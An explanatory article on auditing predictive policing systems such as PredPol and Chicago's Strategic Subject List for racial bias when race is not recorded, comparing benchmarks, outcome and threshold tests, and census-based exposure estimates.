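# Measuring racial bias in predictive policing when race is not recorded

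## How crime forecasts direct police, and where race goes unrecorded

Predictive policing uses statistical forecasts of crime to decide where officers go or whom they watch. Police forces in the United States and Britain began testing it in the early 2010s. Place-based forecasts rank small areas by expected crime, while person-based forecasts rank individuals by their expected involvement in crime, sometimes as victims as well as offenders.

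Civil liberties groups argue that predictive policing systems send police back to communities they already watch heavily, especially Black communities. This claim is hard to check because the forecasts usually have no race field, and related police records often leave race blank or contain an officer's guess. An auditor has to get race data from another source, and which source to use depends on how the forecast works.

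### Forecasting places

PredPol, a commercial program, is the place-based system whose workings are easiest to follow, because its developers published them. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested the method with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. (Two of the paper's authors worked for those forces.) The software lays a grid over the city, with squares 150 metres, or about 500 feet, on a side. Whenever police enter a new crime report, their records system sends on four facts: the date, the time, the type of crime and the address. At four each morning the program takes the past 365 days of reports and calculates a rate for every square:

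$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{i:\, t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_n^i)}$$

Here $\lambda_n(t)$ is the expected rate of crime in square $n$ at time $t$, in crimes per day. The background rate $\mu_n$ is constant over time and high in squares that had many crimes during the year. The sum adds a temporary boost for each earlier crime in the square, where $t_n^i$ is the time of the $i$-th crime. $\theta$ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and $\omega$ controls how fast the boost fades.

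The idea comes from seismology, where one earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. Burglars similarly tend to return to streets they have already robbed. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) describes a version of the model in which each crime also raises the risk in surrounding streets. In the formula above, a crime raises the risk only within its own square.

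In an invented example, let $\theta$ be 0.3 and $\omega$ be 0.1 per day. A square with a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, about seven a year, has a burglary this morning. Its rate jumps by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, to 0.05. The boost shrinks to about 0.015 after a week and 0.0015 after a month. A second square with a background rate of 0.03 and no recent crime ranks below the first for eleven days, then above it again.

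The program estimates $\mu$, $\theta$ and $\omega$ from past crimes. It starts with a guess, calculates the probability that each past crime was an aftershock rather than part of the background, recalculates the three values from those probabilities, and repeats until they converge. It then shows the 20 top-ranked squares on a map. Commanders in Los Angeles handed out the maps at roll call and told officers to "get in the box" whenever they had time to spare.

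Those boxes covered between 0.38% and 1.32% of the land in the three Los Angeles police divisions that took part. In the Southwest Division, 97% of the boxes reappeared the next day and 62% were still there after thirty days. A forecast that updates daily can therefore keep officers on the same few blocks for weeks, which makes it much more important to know who lives there.

Hot spots policing is the older practice. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using data and simple statistical models to find areas with high crime rates and sending officers there. In its simplest form, an analyst counts recent crimes on a map and picks the densest clusters, without a separate background rate or a fading boost. Research had already suggested that patrolling such spots can reduce crime. The analysts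 in the Los Angeles trial relied mostly on maps of the past seven days, and only 27% of the Southwest analyst's boxes reappeared the next day. In tests where officers did not see the forecasts, the algorithm's boxes contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' boxes.

When a human analyst selects the places to police, the choice can also depend on who particular people are. The analyst in Kent relied mainly on the homes, workplaces and known associates of repeat offenders, so the map was based partly on individuals.

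### Forecasting people

Chicago's Strategic Subject List is the person-based system about which most is public. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built it for the city's police, who began using it in 2012. It gave each person a score of up to 500 for the likelihood of becoming a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within 18 months. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the last version of the list drew on:

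- age at latest arrest
- how often the person had been shot, or had been a victim of aggravated assault or battery
- arrests for violence, illegal weapons and drugs
- gang affiliation
- whether the person's involvement in crime was rising

Everyone Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years got a score, whatever the charge. By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores.

The police described a much narrower list, and Superintendent Eddie Johnson spoke of 1,400 individuals who drove the city's gun violence. The Chicago Sun-Times fought for the list and obtained it in 2017. The Cato Institute's *More Data More Problems* quotes the newspaper's report that the list had more than 398,000 entries and that nearly half of the people at the top had never been arrested for illegal gun possession. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) used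 a linear regression to infer the weight of each input from the scores. Age mattered most, with scores falling by about 40 points for each decade of life. Having been the victim of a shooting or an assault mattered far more than an arrest over weapons or drugs, and gang affiliation barely mattered. The scores were informative, since more than a third of the people with a score of 500 were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016. But the top 1,400 people accounted for less than 20% of that year's gun violence.

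The released file had a race field, which is unusual. The Policing in Chicago Research Group's *Chicago Gang Database* (2017) reports that 52% of the people on the list were Black and 25% were Latino. Chicago magazine calculated in 2017 that 56% of the city's Black men aged 20 to 29 had a score, excluding people whose last listed address was outside Chicago.

Pasco County, Florida, used a cruder method, which Kathleen McGrory and Neil Bedi described in the Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted* (September 2020). The sheriff's office gave people points for each arrest, even when prosecutors dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. It raised the scores of people who appeared in five or more police reports, even as witnesses or victims. Every three months a computer produced a pool of names, from which analysts chose about 100 by hand. Deputies then went to these people's homes repeatedly, making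 more than 12,500 visits in five years. The programme targeted almost 1,000 people, at least one in ten of them under 18.

The reporters found no sign that the Pasco list disproportionately targeted people by race. They noted that the county is overwhelmingly white, so the finding is weak evidence of what the same scoring rule would do in a city like Chicago.

### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

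Chicago shut its programme down on 1 November 2019. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica, a name that has since almost disappeared. In 2023, Dell Cameron and Dhruv Mehrotra first reported in WIRED that SoundThinking, the maker of the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, was quietly taking on Geolitica's staff, patents and customers. Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas By Acquiring Predictive Policing* (2023) quotes their report. The EFF, a digital rights group, counted about 38 cities that had used PredPol in 2021, and says SoundThinking bought HunchLab, the other major place-based product, in 2018.

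By its own account, SoundThinking (2025) more than doubled the number of customers for ResourceRouter, its patrol management software, during 2024. Semsar and colleagues note that Baltimore's police have used predictive tools since about 2018.

The largest system to come to light recently is federal. The Associated Press reported on 20 November 2025 that the US Border Patrol was monitoring millions of drivers nationwide, in a story that PBS ran as *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (2025). Cameras record licence plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles by their origin, destination and route. Agents hid some of the cameras in ordinary traffic equipment and also used plate data from other police agencies and private companies, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025). Joseph Cox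 of 404 Media has since found that Border Patrol units also analyse people's financial activity. The units pass what they learn to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of a specific crime, according to a September 2026 passage quoted in Techdirt's *Predictive policing*. Licence plates don't show a driver's race, so if race is recorded at all, it is recorded when an officer stops the driver.

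### Disparity, bias and the two kinds of race

A disparity is a measured difference between racial groups, whatever its cause. Bias is a stronger claim. It can mean a disparity that remains after accounting for a stated legitimate reason, or a systematic error in a measurement.

Chicago shows why the two sorts of bias need to be separated. The Inspector General found that the racial makeup of the people with scores matched that of arrests in the city. Someone who accepts a recent arrest as a legitimate reason to be on the list would see no remaining bias of the first sort. But if police arrest Black residents more often than those residents' conduct warrants, arrest counts are a biased measure of conduct, and a list that matches them has the same bias.

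Arrests in that example are a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for an unrecorded one. Surnames and neighbourhoods can also serve as proxies for race. Self-reported race is the race people state for themselves, as on a census form, while perceived race is the race an officer believes a person to be. The two can differ, and an officer deciding whom to stop can act only on perceived race.

Between a crime and a finished forecast, race can drop out at several points:

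- A place-based forecast attaches to a square of ground, which has residents and passers-by but no race of its own.
- Many reported crimes have no known offender, since a person who finds an empty parking space in the morning can rarely describe the thief.
- Officers who stop someone often write down a guess instead of asking, and some of the guesses are wrong.
- Race fields stay blank on some reports.
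- Forms and databases merge categories, so that a department without a code for Latino, for example, files Latino people as white or Black.

### Why leaving race out does not make a forecast neutral

Chicago's police said that race was not an input to their scores, and that the scores did not overestimate or underestimate risk for any group. Pasco's sheriff said that objective data would reduce bias. They were partly right. The PredPol formula gives two squares with identical crime histories the same predicted rate, whoever lives in them. This rules out one kind of unfairness, in which the same history counts for more in a Black neighbourhood than in a white one.

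It does not correct the histories themselves. Two squares might have 200 residents each, with 180 Black residents in square A and 20 in square B, which is plausible in a city as segregated as Baltimore. If the program sends its one patrol to A, 90% of the residents under patrol are Black, although Black people make up half of the two squares' combined population. The formula produces this disparity using only addresses and dates.

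Whether it is also bias depends on how much crime took place in each square. Suppose that each had 40 thefts over a year, but police learned of 30 in A and 20 in B, because A's residents report more of them or because officers already posted there notice more. If the program treats all of these as background, its rates are 0.082 crimes a day for A and 0.055 for B. It therefore rates A about 50% more dangerous than B, although both had the same number of thefts. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) explains that PredPol uses only reported and discovered incidents, so it forecasts where people will report crime or officers will discover it, which may not be where crime happens. Patrols sent to A can then add to A's records and lead the program to send more patrols there, a cycle known as a feedback loop.

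PredPol's developers can reply that the Los Angeles trial covered only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which police mostly hear about from victims rather than discover on patrol. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because victims underreport all three crimes, as Mohler and colleagues acknowledge, and may do so more in some areas than in others.

Race can affect person-based forecasts through the choice of who gets a score. The New York Times analysis found that being a victim raised a score on Chicago's list more than being arrested did, but victims whom police had never arrested got no score. The list could therefore still have sent police back to people they had already dealt with. The Chicago Office of Inspector General pointed out that the list could include someone whose only arrest was for a non-violent misdemeanour and omit someone with a gunshot wound.

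Suppose two groups of 1,000 men each include 50 shooting victims, and police have recently arrested 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. If victims are as likely as others in their group to have been arrested, a list drawn from recent arrests will contain 30 victims from the first group and 10 from the second. The groups face equal danger, but the first has three times as many victims on the list, even though the calculation includes no race field. It isn't obvious which group this harms, because a score could bring an offer of social services, but it could also bring harsher charges after a later arrest.

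Taking race out also makes the result harder to check. Researchers could count Black and Latino people on the Chicago list because the released file recorded race. PredPol's output was a set of squares on a map, so reporters at The Markup, a news organisation, had to use census data to find out who lived in them.

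## Choosing what to compare: residents, crime or search results

An auditor can use census data to learn who lives in the squares on a forecast map. To judge whether the patrols there are fair, the auditor also needs something to compare them with, which researchers call a benchmark. The choice of benchmark can determine the result.

New York's police used to stop and frisk pedestrians in large numbers, and two 2007 studies examined the practice. Gelman, Fagan and Kiss compared the stops with the previous year's arrests and found that police stopped Black and Hispanic people more often than arrests would predict. Ridgeway compared the stops with the public's descriptions of suspects and found that police stopped Black people less often than the descriptions would predict. The studies reached opposite conclusions about Black pedestrians, but they also differ in other ways, so the choice of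 benchmark may not explain the whole disagreement. *Proactive Policing* (2018), a US National Academies review of policing that aims to prevent crime, describes both.

Auditors of patrols and searches mostly use one of three measures: patrol hours per resident, patrol relative to crime, or the share of searches that find something. An invented city with two neighbourhoods, where everyone is either Black or white, shows how much their results can differ.

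| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Black residents | 6,000 | 28,000 |
| White residents | 54,000 | 12,000 |
| Patrol hours a day | 40 | 60 |
| Recorded crimes a year | 400 | 600 |

### Patrol hours per resident

Nobody records the race of the people a patrol car drives past, so the auditor works out an average from where people live:

$$E_g = \sum_c \frac{N_{gc}}{N_g} \cdot \frac{H_c}{N_c}$$

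Here $E_g$ is the average exposure of group $g$ to patrol, $N_{gc}$ is the number of group members living in area $c$, $N_g$ is the group's citywide population, and $H_c$ and $N_c$ are the area's patrol hours and total residents. North gets 40 hours for 60,000 people, or 0.67 hours per 1,000 residents, and South gets 1.5. Of the city's 34,000 Black residents, 6,000 live in North and 28,000 in South, so their average exposure is (6 × 0.67 + 28 × 1.5) / 34 = 1.35 hours per 1,000. The white average is 0.82. On average, Black residents are therefore exposed to 1.65 times as much patrol as white residents.

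Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data*, applied a formula of this form to New York. US police forces rarely publish where they send officers, so the researchers trained a program to spot police vehicles in 24.8 million images from taxi and ride-share dashboard cameras. They replaced patrol hours in the formula with the chance that an image from a given area shows a police vehicle. This chance was almost 20 times as high in the most heavily policed neighbourhood as in the least. Police vehicles were common both in dense, wealthy commercial districts and in poorer neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents.

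The formula assumes that everyone in an area is equally likely to meet the police. Franchi and colleagues made that more plausible by working with block groups, census areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. In the invented city the areas are far larger, and if officers in South spend most of their time on its Blackest streets, 1.65 is an underestimate. (Residents are also not the only people on a street.)

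Under this measure, an allocation is fair when each group has the same average exposure, and any difference counts as unfair, whatever its cause. It suits people who care about the total effect of policing on a community, including the effects of poverty and segregation. But crime is not spread evenly. To equalise exposure, the city's police would have to move 20 patrol hours a day from South to North, leaving South with 15 recorded crimes for each daily patrol hour and North with fewer than 7. South's residents might reasonably call that neglect. The National Academies committee considered population a poor benchmark for isolating how police treat people because it also reflects differences in offending that have other causes.

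Community advocates replied to the committee that crime in these neighbourhoods is partly a product of long discrimination, so adjusting for it removes some of the unfairness that an audit should find. This is a good reason to report the exposure ratio of 1.65, but as a disparity rather than as police bias. It is also unclear whether a high ratio is bad for the people concerned. Franchi and colleagues point to journalists who found racial inequality in whether New York neighbourhoods had enough homicide detectives, where the complaint was about too little policing.

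### Patrol share against crime share

Most police chiefs would rather compare patrol with crime. The measure is an area's share of patrol divided by its share of crime:

$$R_c = \frac{H_c / H}{K_c / K}$$

$H$ and $K$ are the city's total patrol hours and crimes, and $K_c$ is the number of crimes in area $c$. A value of 1 means that the area's share of patrol matches its share of crime, and a value above 1 means that it gets more patrol than its crime would justify. North has 40% of the patrol and 40% of recorded crime, and South has 60% of each, so both score 1. An auditor using this benchmark would find nothing wrong with an allocation that exposes Black residents to 65% more patrol.

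$K_c$ is the weak point because, like PredPol's forecasts, it includes only the crimes that police know about. According to a national survey of victims, people reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. If patrol matches recorded crime exactly, then patrol per true crime is proportional to the share of crimes that police know about. The table below uses the same patrols and police records as before and changes only the reporting rates. The last two columns show the average neighbourhood score for Black and white residents, based on where they live.

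| Share of crimes reported | True crimes, North and South | Score, North | Score, South | Average, Black residents | Average, white residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North 50%, South 60% | 800 and 1,000 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| North 60%, South 50% | 667 and 1,200 | 1.12 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.09 |

Police overpatrol South relative to its true crime in the first row and underpatrol it in the second, so the conclusion about racial bias reverses. An auditor cannot tell from police data alone which row is right. Differences of this size are plausible, since victims in some districts of Bogotá report a larger share of crimes than victims in others. A victim survey can supply the missing rates, but the main US survey samples households nationwide, so it is of little help with a single neighbourhood.

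An equal-exposure allocation, with 60 hours in North and 40 in South, would match true crime only if South's residents reported crimes at 2.25 times the rate of North's. A modest gap in reporting rates can reverse the result of a close comparison, but in this city only a very large one would remove the case for patrolling South more heavily per resident.

In Seattle, Black people were about 7% of the population but more than half of those whom police arrested for drug offences. To measure who used and sold drugs, Katherine Beckett and colleagues surveyed people at needle exchanges, watched two open-air drug markets for about 40 hours and used records from treatment programmes. White people were a large majority of those using and supplying heroin, methamphetamine and ecstasy. Black people were the largest group only for crack, which accounted for a bigger share of arrests than of street sales.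 The researchers concluded that police had chosen to concentrate on crack and outdoor dealing because of racialised ideas about drug offenders.

Engel, Smith and Cullen (2012) compared arrests with 911 calls about drugs in a later period. The arrests closely matched the calls in both location and the race of the suspects described, so the police seemed to be going where the public asked them to go. Beckett replied that, according to police testimony, the department did not use calls to decide deployment in the years her team had studied. The department had also encouraged people to phone in drug activity, so police attention might have prompted some of the calls.

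The National Academies committee thought that both findings could be true. Black users and sellers might face a higher risk of arrest than white ones, even if arrests matched what callers described. A forecast built on calls will almost automatically do well against Engel's benchmark, because the benchmark is also based on calls. That doesn't answer Beckett's question of whether Black and white users and sellers face the same risk of arrest.

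*A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (Engel et al., 2024) offers a method for separating bias in public reporting from bias in police action. The main source of bias was police action in New York and 911 calls in New Orleans. The method assumes that some parts of the system are fair and assigns the remaining gap to the others, so its results are only as reliable as those assumptions. Engel and colleagues did not claim to know whether callers themselves were biased, but if the New Orleans finding is roughly right, calls are not a neutral measure of crime there.

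Someone also has to decide which crimes to count. The committee asked whether Seattle's police should focus more on crack or on heroin, a question that can't be answered with statistics. In the invented city, if half of South's 600 recorded crimes are drug possession and the auditor leaves these out, South's score rises from 1 to 1.4 and North's falls to 0.7.

A more basic problem with matching patrol to crime is that it assumes the policing does some good. In *Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing*, Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues weighed the harms and benefits of traffic and pedestrian stops in Nashville and New York. They found that the stops fell disproportionately on communities of colour without achieving their stated safety goals. If extra police activity in South prevents no crime, South's crime figures do not justify it.

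### Arrests as a stand-in for offences

Arrest records can misstate each group's share of crime because, as with Chicago's list, arrests can reflect police choices as well as conduct. They are still an appealing benchmark because they usually include race, which many crime reports cannot.

Drug arrests seem to overstate Black Americans' share of drug crime. Franchi and colleagues note that police are far more likely to arrest Black Americans than white Americans for using marijuana, although surveys do not show the same gap in use. Using marijuana arrests as the benchmark would make heavy policing of Black neighbourhoods look justified when it isn't. Many researchers have therefore preferred arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion.

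Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested that preference in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each either Black or white. An incident led to an arrest 56% of the time when the offender was white and 42% of the time when the offender was Black.

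| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |

Arrests for assault and robbery understate the Black share of the offences that police know about, which is the opposite of the error for marijuana. Much of the gap comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville the figures were 54% and 57%. Within each city police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis had about half of all the Tennessee incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white one, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's rate.

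Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why arrest rates are lower where more of the offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. They cannot separate these explanations with their data, and differences in how forces record crimes may also contribute. The study covers only crimes known to police, most Hispanic people appear in it as white, and its 16 states are not a representative sample of the country.

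If police make arrests for 26% of South's 600 recorded crimes and 54% of North's 400, the two arrest rates from Tennessee, South has 156 arrests and North has 216. An auditor who compares patrols with arrests would then give South a patrol score of 1.43 and North 0.69. The auditor would report that police heavily overpatrol the Black neighbourhood, even though patrols match recorded crime exactly. The real problem may be that police solve too few crimes there.

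*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points the other way again, using data on COMPAS, a score that courts use to predict reoffending. It finds a gap of 12% to 19% in recorded reoffending, depending on the method, between otherwise similar Black and white people, and concludes that racial bias in arrests is probably the cause. This does not contradict Fogliato's finding, because reoffending records cover many kinds of crime and Fogliato's data cover only violent crime. Together, the two findings mean that an auditor cannot apply one correction to all arrest data.

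### Search results and the outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed a way round the argument over crime figures. In his outcome test, the auditor ignores how often police search each group and compares how often the searches succeed. The measure is the hit rate:

$$h_g = \frac{\text{searches of group } g \text{ that find contraband}}{\text{all searches of group } g}$$

Comparing search results treats policing as fair if officers require the same strength of evidence before searching anyone. Becker argued that if they do, searches should find contraband, such as drugs or illegal weapons, equally often in each group, even if members of one group carry it more often and are searched more. If police find contraband on 20% of the white people they search and 10% of the Black people, they appear to be searching Black people on weaker evidence. An auditor needs the result of each search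 and the race of the person searched, which officers sometimes leave blank, but doesn't need census data or an estimate of unreported crime.

Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) ran the outcome test on searches by Maryland's state police along Interstate 95. Hit rates for Black drivers were equal to or higher than those for white drivers, which suggested no bias against them, while the rate for Hispanic drivers was about a third as high. Sanga (2009) added the state police's searches elsewhere in Maryland, which were about 70% of the total. With these included, the Black hit rate for 1995 to 1999 was 6 percentage points below the white one.

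A larger problem is that the outcome test can show bias where there is none, even with complete data. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which each group has two types of driver that officers can easily tell apart. White drivers have either a 5% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 5% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance, whatever their race. Their searches find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the Black drivers, so the test wrongly shows bias against Black drivers.

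This is the problem of infra-marginality. A double standard affects people near the threshold for a search, whom officers would search if they belonged to one group but not if they belonged to the other. The hit rate averages over everyone searched, including people so suspicious that any officer would search them. When one group has more of those people, or more obvious cases among them, its hit rate is higher for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

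Comparing hit rates can also hide real discrimination. Suppose police stop 100 Black drivers who each have an 80% chance of carrying contraband and 100 who each have a 20% chance, and search them all. The hit rate is 50%. They also stop 100 white drivers who each have a 50% chance and 100 who each have a 20% chance, but search only the first group, so the hit rate is again 50%. The test detects no discrimination, even though police searched the Black drivers with a 20% chance and not the white drivers with the same chance.

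The standard fix for the outcome test is the threshold test, which estimates how likely officers must think it is that a driver has contraband before they search. The analyst assumes a general shape for the distribution of risk in each group, then finds the distribution and threshold that together best reproduce the search rates and hit rates across many places. Pierson and colleagues applied the test to state patrol stops from 2011 to 2015. Searches found contraband 28% of the time for both white and Black drivers and 22% of the time for Hispanic drivers, so the outcome test suggested bias only against Hispanic drivers. The estimated thresholds were a 20% chance of contraband for white drivers, 16% for Black drivers and 14% for Hispanic drivers, which suggests bias against both Black and Hispanic drivers. Officers might have had a legitimate reason for the lower thresholds if, for example,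 they suspected more serious crimes.

Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the spread of risk, and recent work on New York's pedestrian stops gives some reason for caution. Because officers find it harder to see a person's race after dark, researchers have compared the bars before and after sunset by running the threshold test on each set of stops separately. Yuan and Ye (2026) show in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* that this produces very different spreads of risk for the same racial group in daylight and in darkness, although people presumably do not change what they carry after dark. Their version keeps the spread the same and does not let the bar rise after dark. In simulations of 50 precincts, it caught more of the truly biased ones than the ordinary test, but its estimates of the bars were less accurate.

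In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) avoid estimating the bar. They combine the search rate with the hit rate, and conclude that police discriminate against a group only when officers search its members more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. Suppose officers hold Black people to the same bar as white people, or a higher one. If Black people are the lower-risk group, no larger a share of them will clear the bar, so officers will not search them more often. If they are the higher-risk group, those who clear the bar will be at least as likely to carry contraband, so the hit rate will not be lower. Therefore, if Black people have both a higher search rate and a lower hit rate, officers must be holding them to a lower bar.

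The argument depends on the assumption that, as risk goes up, the Black share of people at each level of risk only rises or only falls. Pierson's two types of driver violate it. If 30% of the Black drivers and 10% of the white drivers belong to the riskier type, officers who apply the same bar to both groups search Black drivers three times as often and succeed less often, and the combined test wrongly shows discrimination. Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption on real data, including police stops, and found that it held approximately. In simulations based on those data, the combined test was nearly always right when it gave a result, though it often gave none.

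Gaebler and Goel then applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California police agencies made in 2022. It showed discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. The outcome test alone pointed to discrimination against white people, compared with Black people, in about a third of the agencies, which Gaebler and Goel consider hard to reconcile with other research. The combined test seems the better choice wherever an auditor has both rates.

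Cherkauskas, Engel and Corsaro (2026) argue in *Understanding Disparities in Policing Outcomes*, a guide for readers of police reports, that no statistical technique can attribute racial differences to the bias of officers or their departments. (Engel also co-wrote the reply to Beckett on Seattle.) The disagreement is partly about definitions. The guide defines bias as a prejudice, which hit rates don't measure. Gaebler and Goel define discrimination as a lower bar for one group, whatever the cause, and their evidence on that narrower question is strong.

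The more serious limitation for auditing a forecast is that all these tests begin after an officer has met someone. Suppose officers in the invented city make one search per patrol hour, choose people in proportion to each neighbourhood's racial makeup, and find contraband in 20% of searches of both Black and white residents. The hit rates are equal, so the outcome test shows no bias. Police still carry out 1.08 fruitless searches a day for every 1,000 Black residents and 0.65 for every 1,000 white residents, the same ratio of 1.65 as for patrol hours.

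## Estimating who is exposed from the census of each place

A place-based forecast directs officers to certain places, which affects the people who live there even before any search. An auditor can estimate whom the forecast exposes to the police by matching its locations to census figures.

### Joining the map to the census

The method takes four steps:

1. Geocode each forecast, which means converting its address into map coordinates.
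2. Find the census area that contains those coordinates.
3. Multiply the number of forecasts in each area by each racial group's share of the area's residents, and add up the results across the jurisdiction.
4. Divide each group's share of that total by its share of the jurisdiction's population.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to this formula:

$$D_g = \frac{1}{P_g} \sum_c \frac{F_c}{F}\, p_{gc}$$

Here $F_c$ is the number of forecasts in area $c$, $F$ is the total for the jurisdiction, $p_{gc}$ is group $g$'s share of the area's residents, and $P_g$ is its share of the jurisdiction's residents. A value of 1 means forecasts fall on the group in proportion to its share of the population.

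Suppose a program places 100 boxes a day on the invented city, 40 in North and 60 in South. North is 10% Black and South is 70% Black, so the method assigns 4 + 42 = 46 boxes to Black residents. They are 34% of the population, so their score is 46/34 = 1.35. White residents are assigned the other 54 boxes and are 66% of the population, so their score is 0.82. The first score is 1.65 times the second, the same ratio as for patrol hours, because the calculation is the same with boxes in place of hours.

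US auditors can choose between two sources of population figures. The census, held every ten years, aims to count everyone and gives race for individual city blocks. The American Community Survey samples households every year. It is more up to date and covers income, but it has sampling error, and its smallest area is the block group.

### 5.9 million PredPol forecasts

*The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (The Markup, 2021) recounts how Dhruv Mehrotra, then a data journalist at Gizmodo, found nearly eight million of PredPol's forecasts on an unsecured cloud server. He had built a search engine for police records, and searching it for "PredPol" led him to the server. Nobody outside the company had previously analysed its actual forecasts across many cities.

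Reporters from The Markup and Gizmodo dropped foreign clients, private security firms, agencies with less than six months of data, and forecasts from outside the contract dates. This left 5.9 million forecasts for 38 US police and sheriff's departments between February 2018 and January 2021. The Census Bureau's geocoder could not place 780 of the 110,814 locations, or 0.7%. Sheriffs often don't patrol the cities inside their county, so the reporters used patrol maps to decide which block groups to include in the comparison.

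They measured exposure because they could not test whether the forecasts were accurate. A patrol may prevent the crime that the software predicted, and almost no department would release records of how officers had responded. Within each jurisdiction, they ranked the block groups by number of forecasts and compared the residents of the top 5% and the bottom 5% with those of the whole jurisdiction. The top 5% was a single block group in the smallest jurisdictions and 125 in Los Angeles.

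| Group | Places (of 38) where its share is higher in the most-targeted block groups than overall | Places where its share is higher in the least-targeted block groups than overall | Median correlation between its share and the number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 | 6 | 0.16 |
| Latino | 21 | 7 | 0.14 |
| White | 8 | 28 | -0.26 |

On average, the Black share of residents was 28% higher in the most-targeted block groups than in the jurisdiction, the Latino share was 16% higher, and the white share was 17% lower. Most white residents lived in block groups with fewer forecasts than the median in 20 places, compared with four places for Black residents and seven for Latino residents. Low-income households were over-represented in the most-targeted block groups in 27 places.

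In one of the extreme cases, a block group of 1,810 people in Jacksonville, Texas, got 12,187 forecasts of assault or vehicle burglary in under two years, about 19 a day. At least 62% of its residents were Black or Latino.

### A strong headline and weak correlations

The reporters lead with the finding that in 32 of the 38 places (84%), the most-targeted block groups had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction overall. The correlations in the last column of the table are much less striking. They are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings of the block groups. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, -1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. The median is 0.16, so in a typical city a block group's Black share is only weakly related to how many forecasts it got.

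Both results come from the same data and are consistent with each other. The first difference is that the 84% is a share of places, regardless of the size of the gap in each. Fresno, where the most-targeted block groups were 45% Latino compared with 39% for the city, counts the same as Portage, Michigan, where the most-targeted block groups had at least seven times the city's proportion of Black residents.

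The correlation also uses every block group, while the headline figure uses only the ends of the ranking. A city could have 100 block groups in which the five with the most forecasts have the highest Black shares of residents, the five with the fewest have the lowest, and forecasts among the other 90 are unrelated to race. The top and bottom 5% would then differ in Black share as much as possible, but the Spearman correlation would be only about 0.27. The median correlation for white residents in the real data is about that strong. Software that picks a few boxes in a city can easily produce this pattern, since most areas get few forecasts whoever lives there.

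The 84% is weaker evidence than it appears, because a place seems to qualify if either group is over-represented. If each group's share in the most-targeted block groups were as likely to be above the city's as below it, and the two groups were unrelated, about 28 of the 38 places would qualify by chance. The contrast between the top and the bottom of the ranking is better evidence. The Black share was above the city's in 25 places at the top and 6 at the bottom, while the white share was above it in 8 at the top and 28 at the bottom. Chance would not produce these differences. The investigation therefore shows convincingly that the heaviest and lightest targeting fell on different groups in most places, but not that race strongly predicts how many forecasts an ordinary neighbourhood gets.

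### The company's reply

Brian MacDonald, the chief executive of PredPol (by then called Geolitica), called the data incomplete and erroneous but did not explain what was missing. He said the errors were test forecasts that the company had generated after contracts ended, and extra forecasts in Jacksonville, where the police had set up too many shifts. The reporters had already removed forecasts from outside the contract dates. They kept the Jacksonville forecasts because the department had received them.

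His more important argument was that the software has no information about who lives where, and that areas get more boxes because their residents report more crime. In The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), he said, "We use crime data as reported to the police by the victims themselves."

MacDonald's reply changes the benchmark from residents to crime. The reporters had no measure of crime apart from police records, so they could not say how much of the disparity they found would remain after accounting for crime. The reply would explain the disparity if victims everywhere reported crime at the same rate, but they don't. According to federal surveys, white victims are less likely to report violent crime than Black or Latino victims, and people earning $50,000 or more a year report crimes 12% less often than those earning $25,000 or less.

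A 12% gap in reporting can produce a much larger gap in forecasts, because the program ranks squares and shows only the top ones. If two areas each have 100 burglaries and residents report 50 in one and 44 in the other, a department with one square to patrol will send officers to the first area every day. But a reporting gap of this size is unlikely to account for all of the difference in a place like Elgin, Illinois, where the software made 2,900 forecasts in 29 months for a low-income housing complex and 154 for a mostly white area four miles away.

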